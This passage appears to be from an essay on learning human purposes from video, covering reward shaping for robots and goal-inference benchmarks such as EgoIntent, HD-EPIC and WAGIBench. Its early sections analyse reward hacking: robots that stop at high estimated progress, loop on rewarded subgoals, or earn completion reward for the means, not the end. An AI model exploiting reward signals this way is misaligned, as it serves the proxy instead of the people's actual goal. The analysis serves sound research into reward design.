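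According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of models that judge robots' behaviour, researchers have barely studied how far a robot can optimise such a model's score before the score stops reflecting the task. The survey proposes checking a trained robot with a panel of other models that were not used in its training. This would expose a quirk of one model, but not an error that all the models share. If every model on the panel had been trained on clips that end with a chopped onion, they might all give high scores to the robot that never cooks.

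### Why potential-based shaping is harmless

Designers keep rewarding the means because robots often learn nothing otherwise. When Yang and colleagues rewarded simulated robots only for complete success, the robots succeeded 0%, 0% and 1% of the time on three tasks. With rewards for stages and progress, they succeeded 96%, 94% and 63% of the time.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to pay for progress without changing which behaviour is best. Potential-based shaping, which earlier turned the soup-maker's rewards into the tidy cook's, adds a term to the reward for each step from state *s* to state *s*′:

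*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ could be an estimate of progress. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives back the potential of the state it leaves. Over *T* steps, these payments add up to

γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the first state and *s*_T is the last. Each state in between contributes the same amount twice, once as a gain on entering and once as a loss on leaving, so it cancels out. If the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which nothing the agent does can change.

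In the onion kitchen, where Φ was 9 for a chopped onion and 0 for a whole one, chopping an onion earns the agent 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the agent then throws the onion away and picks up a whole one, it loses 9, which is discounted to 8.1 because it comes a step later. The loop therefore earns nothing. If the agent instead keeps the chopped onion indefinitely, it loses 0.9 at every step, and these losses, discounted to the starting point, add up to 8.1 and cancel the reward for chopping.

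The cancellation depends on the γ in the formula. If the reward is simply the increase in potential, as in VIP, chopping the onion adds 9 to the return and throwing it away subtracts only 8.1 after discounting. The agent therefore gains 0.9 from its first loop, and it loses no reward by guarding a chopped onion. Tan and colleagues prove that, without the γ, an agent is in effect rewarded for all the time it spends in states with high estimated progress.

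This helps explain why their robots stopped early, although the incentive is weaker than it may sound. If we ignore the time taken to get there, waiting forever at 90% progress is worth 0.9, while finishing and staying finished is worth 1, so a robot sure of success would finish. But if a failed last movement would ruin its work for good, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. With potential-based shaping, the robot would also lose the 0.9 by waiting, so only the reward for finishing affects whether it should try.

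The proof assumes an unlimited future, but practice sessions end. If a session in the onion kitchen stops after five steps with the onion chopped, the agent keeps 0.9⁵ × 9, or about 5.3. A cut-off in training can therefore reward a means, just as a cut-off in a clip can. The system in *Event2Reward* reduces this problem by giving final states a potential of zero, so the agent gives back its gains when the task ends. After 30 minutes of training, its robots succeeded 60.0% of the time on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% for robots rewarded only for success.

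Potential-based shaping also preserves a mistaken goal. Tan and colleagues add it to a reward of 1 for completing the task, but their system counts the task as complete when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. If that estimate came from clips of chopping, the robot would get its completion reward for a chopped onion, and the shaping would help it learn to stop there.

### Paying for a step only once

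Another safe arrangement is to have a planner choose the robot's steps. The planner tells the robot to chop an onion, judges when the chopping is finished, and then tells it to cook. A reward for chopping can train that skill without harm if the reward stops when the planner moves on, because the robot can't choose to chop instead of cooking.

For tasks such as putting several cubes in a bin, *AGM* (2026) describes a fixed list of steps that alternates between picking up and placing, with a pointer that records which repetition is under way. Images alone may not show this, since the first and second pick can look almost identical, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of progress rewards. In *ACE* (2026), the planner retries a step that it judges incomplete and ends the trial after three failures. *Robometer* also divides some long tasks into stages when training robots.

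The planner has to judge each step correctly. Yang and colleagues' system normally checks for a firm grip before moving on from the grasping stage. Without this check, robots often carried an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way. Yang and colleagues also say their method suits tasks whose stages come in a consistent order. That could be a problem in a kitchen, where one cook heats the stock before chopping the onion and another heats it afterwards.

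A designer can also limit the rewards without using a planner. The agents in *ERA* (2025) get a reward for each subgoal only the first time they achieve it, which would have stopped the boat from gaining reward by circling. Xie and colleagues reward retrieving frames only if the final answer is correct. This prevented the pointless retrieval, and rewarding useful steps still helped. On a benchmark of very long videos, their system answered 42.3% of questions correctly, compared with 37.7% for a version that got no reward for intermediate steps. However, the rule works because they already know the correct answers. A designer who has only a clip of someone chopping an onion has no equivalent way to check whether dinner turned out as the cook wanted.

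### Moving to another kitchen

A potential based on value depends on the kitchen in which the program learned it. In the three-state example, the instrumental state is worth (*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε) more than the common state. With *M* = 20, this difference is 18.6 when ε is 0.01 and 9.5 when ε is 0.5, although the person wants the same thing in both cases.

If the new robot calculates its shaping from the states it actually reaches, an outdated potential can't change which behaviour is best, because the proof holds for any Φ. But it can still waste a lot of practice. A robot in a kitchen with no gas would get an immediate reward for chopping, and would take time to learn that later losses cancel it. *Event2Reward* similarly notes that progress models that mistake a setback for an advance reward the actions that caused it. When Tan and colleagues used their progress model on new tasks without adapting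 it to a demonstration, success fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, even though they kept the shaping formula.

The danger is greater if a program has included the shaping bonus in its estimate of what the person wants. In the original kitchen, the effort of chopping (−1) and the shaping bonus (8.1) add up to 7.1, and the program may record this as the reward for chopping a whole onion. As with the tidy cook, behaviour in that kitchen won't reveal the error. Suppose a robot then uses that reward in a kitchen where the knife is too blunt to cut. If the shaping bonus were recalculated there, it would add nothing for an onion that stayed whole, leaving only the −1 for effort, so the robot would stop. With the recorded reward, the robot gets 7.1 for every failed attempt and keeps sawing at the same onion.

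## Whether more video reveals the purpose

If a clip ends too early to show a purpose, a longer one may help. Starting the recording earlier can show preparations, such as a woman putting stock on the stove before she chops an onion. Ending it later can show what she does with the chopped onion. In the example discussed earlier, seeing her cook the onion favoured soup over knife practice by about 2.6 to 1.

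Later footage can also show when she stops. Someone making soup for four might chop two onions and leave six in the bag, while a student practising her cuts has a reason to keep going. If the clip ends after the second onion, a viewer can't tell whether the woman stopped there or kept chopping.

Accidents are informative too. Suppose she knocks the chopped onion onto the floor and has a bag of ready-chopped onion in the freezer. A soup-maker would probably use the bag, while the student would fetch another whole onion. The accident changes her circumstances, much as Amin and Singh's experimenter does by moving the walls of a maze, but nobody has to arrange it.

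### Learning goals from failed actions

Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, made an early attempt to use such accidents. They argued that a network trained only on successful actions can't learn to separate what people do from what they are trying to do. They therefore used videos in which something goes wrong, each marked with the moment when the action stopped being intentional. They split each video into one-second clips and trained a network to classify each clip as before, during or after that moment, without giving it descriptions of goals at this stage.

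The network classified 77.9% of clips correctly, compared with 64.0% for one first trained on a large labelled collection of successful actions. Random guessing would give 33.3%. Epstein and Vondrick then froze the network and trained a simple decoder to read from it the goal before the failure and the mishap after it, each as a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game". The decoder's first guess at each word was right 36.3% of the time on average, compared with 30.0% when it used the network trained on successes. It got all three words right in 3.3% of cases, compared with 2.1%.

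In another test, the researchers changed the network's representation of a failed action just enough for the network to classify it as intentional. The correct goal then appeared among the decoder's five best guesses 1.6 percentage points more often.

These gains are small, but they suggest that failures contain information about goals. However, a failure mostly reveals the nearest goal. A man who falls off a skateboard was trying to stay on it, but the fall doesn't show why he was skating. Epstein and Vondrick also got the goals by asking online workers "What was the goal in this video?" rather than from the people filmed. A correct answer therefore means only that the decoder's output matched a viewer's answer.

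### What people can infer before the outcome

*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong et al., 2026) measured how much people and AI models can infer from footage that stops early. Annotators divided 32 Ego4D recordings into steps of at most 10 seconds, 3,014 in all, and cut each one just before its outcome became visible. They labeled each step with its local intent (what the person is trying to do in this step), its procedural intent (what the step contributes to the wider procedure), and the next action. In one kitchen clip, the local intent is to grasp a noodle packet, the procedural intent is to make instant noodles, and the next action is to pick the packet up.

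The procedural intent is the closest of these to a purpose, but it is only one level above the action. The models' instructions define it as a "near-term procedural subgoal" and warn against inferring a broad goal from the scene or the objects. For a woman chopping an onion, "preparing vegetables" would be a suitable answer, but "feeding her family" would not.

Pan and colleagues tested 15 models that accept images or video as well as text. Each model received only the clip, not the name of the activity. Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how closely its meaning matched the annotators' label. On procedural intent, these scores differed from human judges' scores by 12.5 points on average, so they are more reliable when averaged over many steps than for single answers.

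Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, a model from ByteDance, did best on the full set, with an average of 55.1. Three people also answered the questions for 320 of the steps:

| 320 steps | Local intent | Procedural intent | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's score | 78.3 | 73.1 | 60.8 |
| Doubao's score | 59.7 | 56.2 | 45.5 |
| Share people considered answerable | 91.6% | 84.9% | 70.8% |

People scored lower on procedural intent than on local intent because they more often thought that the clip didn't show enough. They scored zero on any question they considered unanswerable. Dividing each score by the share of questions they considered answerable gives about 86 in all three columns, so when people thought they could answer, they did about equally well at every level.

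Most people considered the next action unpredictable for 29.1% of the steps. Another 32.8% had several reasonable next actions. Someone holding a chopped onion over a board might tip it into a pan or reach for a second onion, and a viewer who expected either would have understood the scene.

Slightly longer clips seem to help. People considered the procedural intent answerable for 80.0% of steps shorter than a second and 90.2% of steps lasting four to ten seconds. But the two groups contained different steps, and longer actions may simply be easier to recognise.

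The 15 models don't include the strongest ones available in late 2026, so the gap between people and models may have narrowed since. The answerability figures are likely to stay accurate longer because they depend mainly on the footage, although a better model might detect cues that people miss.

### Letting the clip run on

Pan and colleagues also let some clips run past the cut-off. They compared three endings for the same 508 steps, and averaged the scores of four models:

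| Where the clip ends | Local intent | Procedural intent | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 49.8 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| After the outcome appears | 57.6 | 57.1 | 41.3 |
| After the next step begins | 55.2 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

Revealing the outcome raised the local intent score by 7.81 points, and revealing the start of the next step raised the next action score by 13.17. These gains are unsurprising because the extra footage showed the models the answers. The procedural intent score rose by only about 2 points in either case.

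The way the team made the labels could explain this result, even if later footage does reveal purposes. Reviewers checked that the visible part of each clip supported its procedural intent. If a purpose became clear only later, it wasn't supposed to be in the labels, so later footage had little left to reveal. The extensions were also short, so a few more frames of the onion clip might show the woman reaching for a pan but wouldn't show the soup.

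A fairer test would use purposes that annotators could identify only after watching the whole recording, and measure how often models identified them as the clip grew longer. The EPIC-KITCHENS participants' own one-sentence goals could serve as labels.

### Why 15 seconds of history lowered scores

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the same cut-off and started the clips earlier. They tested four models on 640 steps, showing the current step alone, with 5 or 15 seconds of history, or with the whole previous step. All four models had their highest average scores with the current step alone. Adding 15 seconds of history lowered the averages of three models by 6.4, 5.9 and 3.6 points. The fourth model's average fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Every model's score for procedural intent also fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points, although one might expect history to help most with that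 question.

But the models always received 16 frames, spread evenly over the video, so adding history left fewer frames for the current step. A half-second step fills all 16 frames when the video contains nothing else. With 15 seconds of history added, the frames are about a second apart, and only the last one shows the current step. A ten-second step with the same history would still get about seven frames.

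The losses follow this pattern. With 15 seconds of history, average scores fell by 10.5 points for steps shorter than a second, fell by 6.5 points for steps of one to two seconds, and hardly changed for longer steps. The experiment therefore can't show that history is harmful, and Pan and colleagues don't claim that it is. They suggest giving models the usual frames of the current step plus a separate set for the history, and testing the models on steps that are ambiguous without that history.

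Losing frames may explain only part of the 10.5-point loss. When the models saw only the last frame of a step, three of them did significantly better than with all 16, and the fourth did about as well. For steps shorter than a second, the models did better with the full set of frames, but only by about 1.7 points on average. If one frame is usually enough, most of the loss probably has another cause. The older frames may have distracted the models, so that a model asked about the chopping described the woman opening the drawer.

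The models also made little use of frame order. Shuffling the frames significantly lowered the score of only one model, by 2.4 points. Order may not matter within a step of a few seconds, where neighbouring frames look much alike, but it would matter in a ten-minute recording, because a person carries out the means before reaching the end. A model that ignored the order could detect chopping and cooking in the recording, but could not determine that the woman cooked what she had chopped.

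### People with 5 seconds and people with 30

People offer a cleaner test of whether earlier footage helps, because they aren't limited to 16 frames. For *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about the camera wearer's goal, beliefs and next actions at moments in Ego4D recordings. Four people answered 225 of these questions after watching either the last 5 or the last 30 seconds before the moment in question.

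The longer clips made almost no difference to accuracy. In *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), people identified the goal 89% of the time after 5 seconds and 88% after 30. Accuracy was 71% and 72% for beliefs, and 77% and 78% for next actions. Liu, Li and colleagues found that the longer clip helped people answer some questions but led them to abandon correct answers to others. They suggest that it may have drawn attention away from the final moments, which matter most for beliefs and next actions. With only four viewers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

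Earlier footage does help with some of the questions. Someone who has already checked the oil in a lawnmower is unlikely to believe it needs more, but a viewer must have seen the check to infer this. In another example, a single frame doesn't show what a person in a field is doing, but the earlier footage shows them gathering wheat into bundles.

The high scores for goals depend on which wrong answers people could choose. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo, a language model, written descriptions of a five-minute clip, including what happened after the moment in question, and used it to generate the person's goal. They then gave it only the earlier descriptions and used it to generate three wrong goals. In many of the wrong goals, the person was acting for a class, a tutorial, a demonstration or a competition. Li and colleagues considered such goals unlikely and removed them with a list of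 keywords, leaving three options per question.

The filter removed the kind of goal that is hardest to rule out, such as the cookery student's. This is reasonable in a test of everyday understanding, since few people in home videos are preparing for a class. But it means the 89% score shows that people can tell making soup from washing up, for example, without testing whether they can tell it from practising.

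Models also do well on the goal questions. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, chose the right goal 86.0% of the time, but scored only 46.7% for beliefs and 40.1% for next actions. It did much worse when it had to describe the goal in its own words. About three-quarters of its answers were true, but only 20.2% were both true and informative. A vague answer such as "She is preparing food" is likely to be true, but it fits both the soup-maker and the student, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

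### How much video a question needs

A question about a long video may depend on only part of it. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik, 2023) proposed measuring how much is needed with a temporal certificate, the smallest set of excerpts that would convince a person on their own that an answer is correct. The certificate's length is the total length of those excerpts. For example, a viewer who knows that a ten-second clip has only one label needs to see only a fraction of a second to recognise skiing.

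Mangalam and colleagues wrote more than 5,000 multiple-choice questions about three-minute clips from Ego4D, typically about what a person was doing overall. Annotators rejected any question whose certificate, the footage a viewer needs to see to verify the answer, was shorter than 30 seconds. In a sample of 100 questions, the median certificate was about 100 seconds, more than five times as long as in any other dataset they examined. People answered 76% of questions correctly if they watched the whole clip before reading the question, and 67% if they had less than a minute to answer. The best video model at the time answered 32% correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

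A certificate can be much shorter than the recording it comes from. To confirm that the onion went into the soup in the earlier ten-minute recording, a viewer might need only a few seconds each of the woman chopping the onion, tipping it into the pot, and serving the soup. The certificate is perhaps ten seconds long, but its parts are minutes apart. A model given 16 evenly spaced frames would get one every 40 seconds and could miss the 20 seconds of chopping. A way to find the right moments would help it more than extra footage.

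Some questions about purpose have no certificate. The soup-maker and the tidy cook, for example, behave identically, so no set of excerpts could show which of them was recorded.

Questions like this rarely get into a benchmark. Mangalam and colleagues discarded questions if annotators couldn't confirm the answer from the video, and Li and colleagues required that viewers could infer the goal from the footage before the moment in question. Fair marking requires such rules, but they mean that even a perfect score would show only that a model can find the purposes that footage reveals.

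### Scripted goals and other records

Researchers who choose the goals themselves can know the right answer without relying on the footage. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this for the WAGIBench dataset in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*. They wanted to test whether smart glasses could work out what a wearer needs before the wearer asks. They wrote 165 short scripts, and 348 participants acted them out while wearing glasses with a camera and a microphone. In one script, the participant puts an object in a recycling bin and then looks at a different kind of object. The scripted goal is to look up whether the second object can be recycled. The 3,477 recordings average about 30 seconds.

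When people chose between the scripted goal and three similar alternatives, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the best model. With less similar alternatives, the figures were 97% and 91%. Even the "similar" alternatives could be fairly easy to reject. When the goal was to look up how to train a dog to sit, one alternative was to look up how to care for a tree.

Models did worse when they had to state the goal without a list of options. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, did best of the eight models that Veerabadran and colleagues tested this way on the full dataset. They report that it produced relevant goals 55% of the time, whereas it chose correctly 88% of the time when it had options. The 55% is an average of scores from another language model, which gave one point for a very relevant goal and half a point for a borderline one, so the share of very relevant goals was lower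 if any answers were borderline.

Veerabadran and colleagues also gave the models transcripts of speech, the contents of seven apps such as a calendar and a messaging service, and written summaries of up to five earlier recordings of the same wearer. Language models had generated the app contents to fit the scripts. When one of these kinds of evidence was relevant to a recording, adding it raised scores by up to 35% on multiple choice and up to 30% on goals that the models wrote themselves.

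Speech helped more than the apps or the earlier recordings, probably because the apps and recordings included a lot of irrelevant material. Removing the irrelevant apps raised scores by up to another 12%, while removing the irrelevant recordings added at most 5.6%. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant material.

A few lines of text may therefore reveal a person's purpose better than many minutes of video. A calendar entry for a family dinner at seven would be better evidence of why a woman is chopping an onion at six than another half-hour of kitchen footage from that afternoon. The summaries of earlier recordings are also a small step towards the continuous record of one person that Steinhardt and Evans called for. In one example, a person has used an app for a guided recovery routine after runs. When the same person finishes a workout on an exercise machine, a model given a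 record of this habit can guess that they want a similar routine.

But the goals in WAGIBench are requests to an assistant, which are themselves means. About two-thirds of them are searches. People look up whether something can be recycled so that they can put it in the right bin, and they may want to do that to reduce waste or to avoid a fine. In the onion example, a correct answer might be "search for an onion soup recipe", which doesn't show who the soup is for. That is enough for an assistant that only has to run the search, but not for one that has to decide whether to suggest a takeaway instead.

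The scripts also make the participants' purposes unusually easy to state. Participants looked at the object because they were following a script and the researchers were paying them $50 an hour. A viewer who correctly gave a participant's purpose as "to take part in a study" would have gotten the test question wrong.

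## Whether narration and stated reasons reveal the purpose

A spoken sentence could reveal a purpose that even a long recording leaves unclear. If the woman with the onion says "This is for tonight's soup", and means it, viewers don't have to infer her purpose from how she holds the knife. Most large video datasets come with text, so a program might learn purposes from the words and use the footage only to learn what the actions look like. Whether that works depends on who supplied the words and what they knew.

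### Three kinds of text

The text attached to a clip may be an annotator's account of the movement, an annotator's guess at the reason for it, or the filmed person's own account. Ego4D's narrations describe movement, as in "C chops the onion", where C is the person wearing the camera. *HierVL* (Ashutosh, Girdhar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the annotators had to pretend they were describing the video over the phone to a friend who couldn't see it. This is a good way to get a full description of what is visible, but the annotators knew no more about the wearer's plans than any other viewer.

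An annotator who writes "she is making soup" is guessing at a reason, though often correctly. The EgoIntent labels for what a step contributes to a procedure are guesses of this kind, and language models now write such guesses too. For the training captions in *EgoCaptioner*, one model wrote an overview of each video and another checked it. The overview included the wearer's goal only "when the goal is apparent". In a later stage of training, the captioning system was rewarded for stating the same facts as these captions, including facts about purpose. It therefore learned to match another model's guess about the wearer's purpose, whether or not that guess was right.

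The person in the video can describe plans that no camera recorded, but someone has to ask about them. Participants in the original EPIC-KITCHENS dataset described each action only in a short phrase such as "wash carrot". *HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset, asked people to say how and why as well. *WhyAct* (Ignat, Castro and colleagues, 2021) collected reasons from vlogs, in which people film their daily routines and talk about them. *EgoPlan-Bench* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to extract goals from other people's narrations.

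| Dataset | Who supplied the words | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Ego4D narrations | Annotators | Each visible action |
| Ego4D summaries | Annotators | The activity and setting over about five minutes |
| EPIC-KITCHENS (2018) | The people filmed | Each action, plus one sentence on the overall goal |
| EgoIntent | Annotators | The intent of a step and its place in a procedure |
| HD-EPIC | The people filmed | Each action, with how and why when relevant |
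| WhyAct | Vloggers, interpreted by crowdworkers | Reasons chosen from a list |
| EgoPlan-Bench | A language model reading narrations | Goals at three levels |

### Tying clips to summaries

Ego4D's summaries seem to be the easiest source of purposes, since each describes the overall activity in five minutes of video. Ashutosh and colleagues trained a network on about 120,000 of these summaries and 3.8 million narrations. They wanted it to learn what a person was doing from the narrations and why from the summaries.

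The network turns each clip into a list of numbers, *v*, and each sentence into another list, *n*. It measures how well the two fit by multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding up the results, written *v*·*n*. For each clip, training tries to raise

log( Σ<sub>matching</sub> *e*<sup>*v*·*n*</sup> / Σ<sub>all</sub> *e*<sup>*v*·*n*</sup> )

where the upper sum covers the sentences that match the clip and the lower sum covers every sentence in the current batch. If one matching sentence has a score of 2 and three others have 0, the fraction is about 0.71. Raising the matching score to 4 brings it to 0.95.

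The second level uses the same formula on whole videos. The network takes 16 clips spread across a video and combines their numbers, either by averaging them or with a layer that can account for their order. It then learns to match the result with the video's summary, and to match the combined narrations with that summary too. Training alternates between the levels and adjusts the same clip network at both, so the summary can affect how the network represents a one-second clip.

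In the onion example, the clip level still groups chopping for soup with chopping for salad, but the video level separates them if the summaries mention soup and salad. Lin and colleagues had deliberately treated neighbouring clips as mismatches, but Ashutosh and colleagues dropped this rule because different actions by the same person may share an intention. They give an example in which their network placed two clips from different videos close together. The clips showed different steps, but both people were making bread.

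They compared the network with Lin and colleagues' version, which had learned only from clips and narrations. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%:

| Test | Clips only | Clips and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Find the video that fits a summary | 89.0% | 95.4% |
| Find the version with its clips in the right order | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Find the clip that fits a narration, among different videos | 90.1% | 90.5% |
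| Find the clip that fits a narration, within one video | 54.0% | 52.4% |

The summaries helped with whole videos and made little difference to single clips. But the older network already scored 89.0% without training on summaries, so the individual actions usually reveal the activity. A version that averaged the clips, discarding their order, scored 95.2%. Matching a summary therefore seems to depend on which actions appear in a video, and hardly at all on which action leads to which. When order did matter, even the best version scored less than seven points above guessing.

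Ashutosh and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from another test, in which replacing the summaries with combined narrations cut accuracy at finding the right video to 20.0%. They infer that combined step descriptions can't replace a person's statement of the overall intent. The older network's 89.0% suggests a more mundane explanation, that the layer for combining clips had never been trained on the kind of text used in the test.

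The training also helped with other tasks, raising accuracy at sorting how-to videos into 100 categories from 53.4% to 64.6%. *What Changed and What Could Have Changed?* (2025) adopts both levels of the training.

A summary may not give a purpose. In one of Ashutosh and colleagues' examples, the narrations include "he cleans the painting brush" and the summary is "he was painting in a drawing room". The summary explains why he cleaned the brush but not why he was painting, which he might have done for money or for pleasure. A summary can also miss the purpose because of the five-minute limit. If the woman starts the soup in the sixth minute, an accurate summary of the first five might say only that she prepared vegetables.

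### Reasons from the people filmed

HD-EPIC comes closer to Anscombe's question "Why?" because the people who performed the actions also narrated them. Nine people recorded everything they did in their kitchens for at least three days, producing 41 hours of video. They then watched the recordings, paused at each action, and said aloud what they had done, adding how and why when relevant. The narrations cover 59,454 actions, averaging two seconds each. Perrett and colleagues found a reason in the narrations for 11,540 of these actions, or about 19%.

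Most of the reasons they print give the immediate purpose of the action. One participant moved a stack of plates to the right hand to free the left for turning off the tap. Another pushed a bag of potatoes along a shelf so that the fridge would close, and another picked up two pieces of lemon to weigh them. In each case, the reason is more or less the next thing the person did, and a recording that ran a few seconds longer would probably have shown it.

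In one example, someone brushed a bit of onion skin off a chopping board "because I don't want to accidentally eat it". Unlike the other examples, no later frame could show this purpose, because the person was trying to prevent something from happening. Narration has a clear advantage over longer footage here. From the footage alone, a viewer could guess that the cook wanted a clean board, but would have trouble telling whether the cook disliked onion skin or mess.

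Perrett and colleagues turned some of the reasons into multiple-choice questions. A model gets a clip of an action and has to pick the reason the participant gave from five options. Normally, at least two of the wrong answers are reasons that participants gave for the same action on other occasions. Language models without the video got about 22% right, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so general knowledge of kitchens isn't enough to answer the questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 43.2% with the video, and LLaVA-Video, a smaller model trained partly on first-person footage, got 51.2%.

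Models have improved a good deal since. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic and Visual Evidence for Efficient Long-Video Reasoning*, reached 75.4% with a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system writes notes and indexes objects from the full video, then looks up what each question needs. They credit part of their overall improvement to the stronger model. Three people averaged 92.5% on a sample of questions about actions, but only a quarter of those were "why" questions.

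These scores show that a clip of a few seconds often contains evidence of what comes next, such as a free hand moving towards a tap. They aren't evidence that models can identify more distant purposes, since the participants rarely seem to have mentioned any. If the woman said she was chopping the onion "to put it in the pan", a model could pick this answer correctly without knowing about the soup.

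Perrett and colleagues also tried replacing the video with text:

| What Gemini 1.5 Pro received | Questions about recipes | Questions about actions |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 60.5% | 39.6% |
| A list of action labels | 79.0% | 31.3% |
| The participants' full narrations | 82.6% | 63.6% |

The full narrations helped a great deal with the questions about actions, but this result is nearly circular because the researchers took most of the answers from those narrations. The recipe questions, which covered what dishes people made and when they carried out each step, are more informative. On these, bare action labels worked almost as well as narrations that included reasons. A long enough list of movements can therefore be used to identify the dish, provided that it includes steps after the chopping.

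### Reasons from vlogs

Vloggers often explain their actions without being asked. Ignat and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions a mess and friends about to visit, then says it's time to clean. They collected 1,077 clips of 24 everyday actions from five YouTube channels, with each clip lasting between 10 seconds and three minutes.

The WhyAct labels are annotators' interpretations of the vloggers' accounts, not the vloggers' own words. Ignat and colleagues took most of the possible reasons from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and added some that crowdworkers suggested repeatedly. For cleaning, the options included "remove dirt", "do not like dirtiness", "declutter" and "company was coming". Three workers watched each clip and ticked every reason they heard or saw, and a reason counted if at least two of them chose it.

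The workers also recorded where they had found the reasons. They relied on speech alone for 496 clips, on both speech and pictures for 423, and on pictures alone for only 55, about 5%. There was no clear majority among the workers for the other 103. The share for speech is probably higher than in ordinary video, since the researchers had looked for passages with a word like "because" near the action. But they had also removed clips with little movement, so there was a fair chance of finding reasons in the pictures.

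The models of the time did poorly. Ignat and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of a model's choices that were right with the share of the right reasons it found. The best model scored 43.59 out of 100 using the transcript, and a version that also received the video scored 41.11. A baseline that always chose the most common reason for an action scored 40.64. Current models would probably do much better. The baseline also shows that knowing why people usually do something is a decent substitute for asking them about some actions but almost useless for others. It scored 55.42 for cleaning and 7.66 for writing.

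Vloggers also have an audience. Ignat and colleagues note that the videos mostly present ideal routines, so a vlogger who cooks from scratch may give healthy eating as the reason and not mention the income from the channel. Making the video may even be the main reason for cooking that day.

### Goals that change level with the length of the video

If people haven't stated their goals, a language model can try to infer those goals from a list of actions. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this with narrations from EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D. GPT-4 divided each video into an overall goal, subgoals and secondary subgoals. In one example, the overall goal was to make coffee with milk and toast with butter and jam. Making the coffee was a subgoal, and brewing it into a mug was a secondary subgoal.

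Chen and colleagues noticed that these levels don't correspond across videos, because the overall goal of a short video may be only as complex as a secondary subgoal of a long one. They therefore pooled the goals from all three levels and kept the roughly 3,300 that took between 4 and 20 actions. This was reasonable for their benchmark, which tests whether a model can choose the next action towards a given goal. The human checkers confirmed the next action but didn't check whether the person in the video actually had that goal.

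The same labels are an unreliable guide to people's ends because the overall goal can change with the length of the recording. In a two-minute recording of the woman with the onion, the overall goal might be to chop an onion. In a 20-minute recording, the same chopping might be a secondary subgoal of making soup. A program that treated overall goals as ends would identify her end as chopped onion in the first case and soup in the second. A reward model that uses the last frame as its goal makes the same mistake, since the last frame also depends on when the recording stops.

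Higher levels of a recording describe larger activities, but only sometimes what those activities are for, so the top level may not be a purpose at all. "Making coffee and toast" covers two separate projects in the same video and isn't the reason for brewing the coffee. People brew coffee because they want coffee. If we asked one of them why, the answer might be "to wake up", which GPT-4 couldn't have found in a list of kitchen actions.

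People who write recipes describe steps at different levels of detail, and this affects the labels in HD-EPIC, where each recipe step has its own preparation. If a recipe has a step called "chop tomato", washing the tomato is preparation. But if the step is "Add chopped onions and stir", the chopping is preparation. Two cooks could chop in the same way for the same soup and get different labels because they wrote their recipes differently.

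### How people choose a description

The filmed person's own account has a similar problem, because one action can have several true descriptions, as with Anscombe's man at the pump. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed action identification theory to explain which description a person has in mind. A low-level description is about how someone does a thing, and a high-level one is about why, or with what effect. In 1987 they proposed that people move towards the highest level at which they can still carry out the action. A practised cook can chop while thinking about dinner, but a beginner may have to think about keeping her fingers away from the blade.

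Two women with the same purpose could therefore give different answers. The beginner might say that she was trying to cut even slices, and a program might mistake her for the cookery student. The same woman's answer could also change halfway through an onion if the knife slipped.

People's habits also differ. *Levels of Personal Agency* (Vallacher and Wegner, 1989) measured these differences with a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form. HD-EPIC has only nine participants, so a few people's habits could affect a large share of its stated reasons.

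The task of narrating could also affect the level at which people explain their actions. HD-EPIC's participants described about 24 actions per minute of video, which kept their attention on small movements. This may be why so many of their reasons concern the next movement. An audience should have the opposite effect, according to the theory, because it reminds people of how they want others to see them. A vlogger might therefore give a much broader reason for the same chopping than an HD-EPIC participant would.

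Asking people directly about a higher purpose can influence their answer. In *The Emergence of Action*, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) tested the idea that people readily accept a new description of what they are doing if it is more comprehensive than the one they had in mind. In one experiment with 61 students, they led some to think about the details of going to college, such as studying, and others to think about its broader meaning. Those who began with the details were more inclined to accept broader descriptions afterwards. If an interviewer goes through an hour of knife strokes with a cook and then asks whether it was all for her family, she may say yes even though she wouldn't have offered that reason herself. The theory also predicts that people then act on the new description, so the question could change her purpose in cooking.

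### Whether people know their own reasons

People may also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, as an outsider would. In support, they cited evidence that observers' guesses closely resembled participants' own explanations.

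If they are right, the difference between a person's own account and an annotator's guess may be smaller than it looks. HD-EPIC's participants, for example, watched their recordings as they explained them. Someone who sees herself push a bag of potatoes and then close the fridge can work out that she pushed the bag in order to close the fridge, whether or not she remembers intending it. The recording reminds her what she did, but it also helps her make a convincing guess about why.

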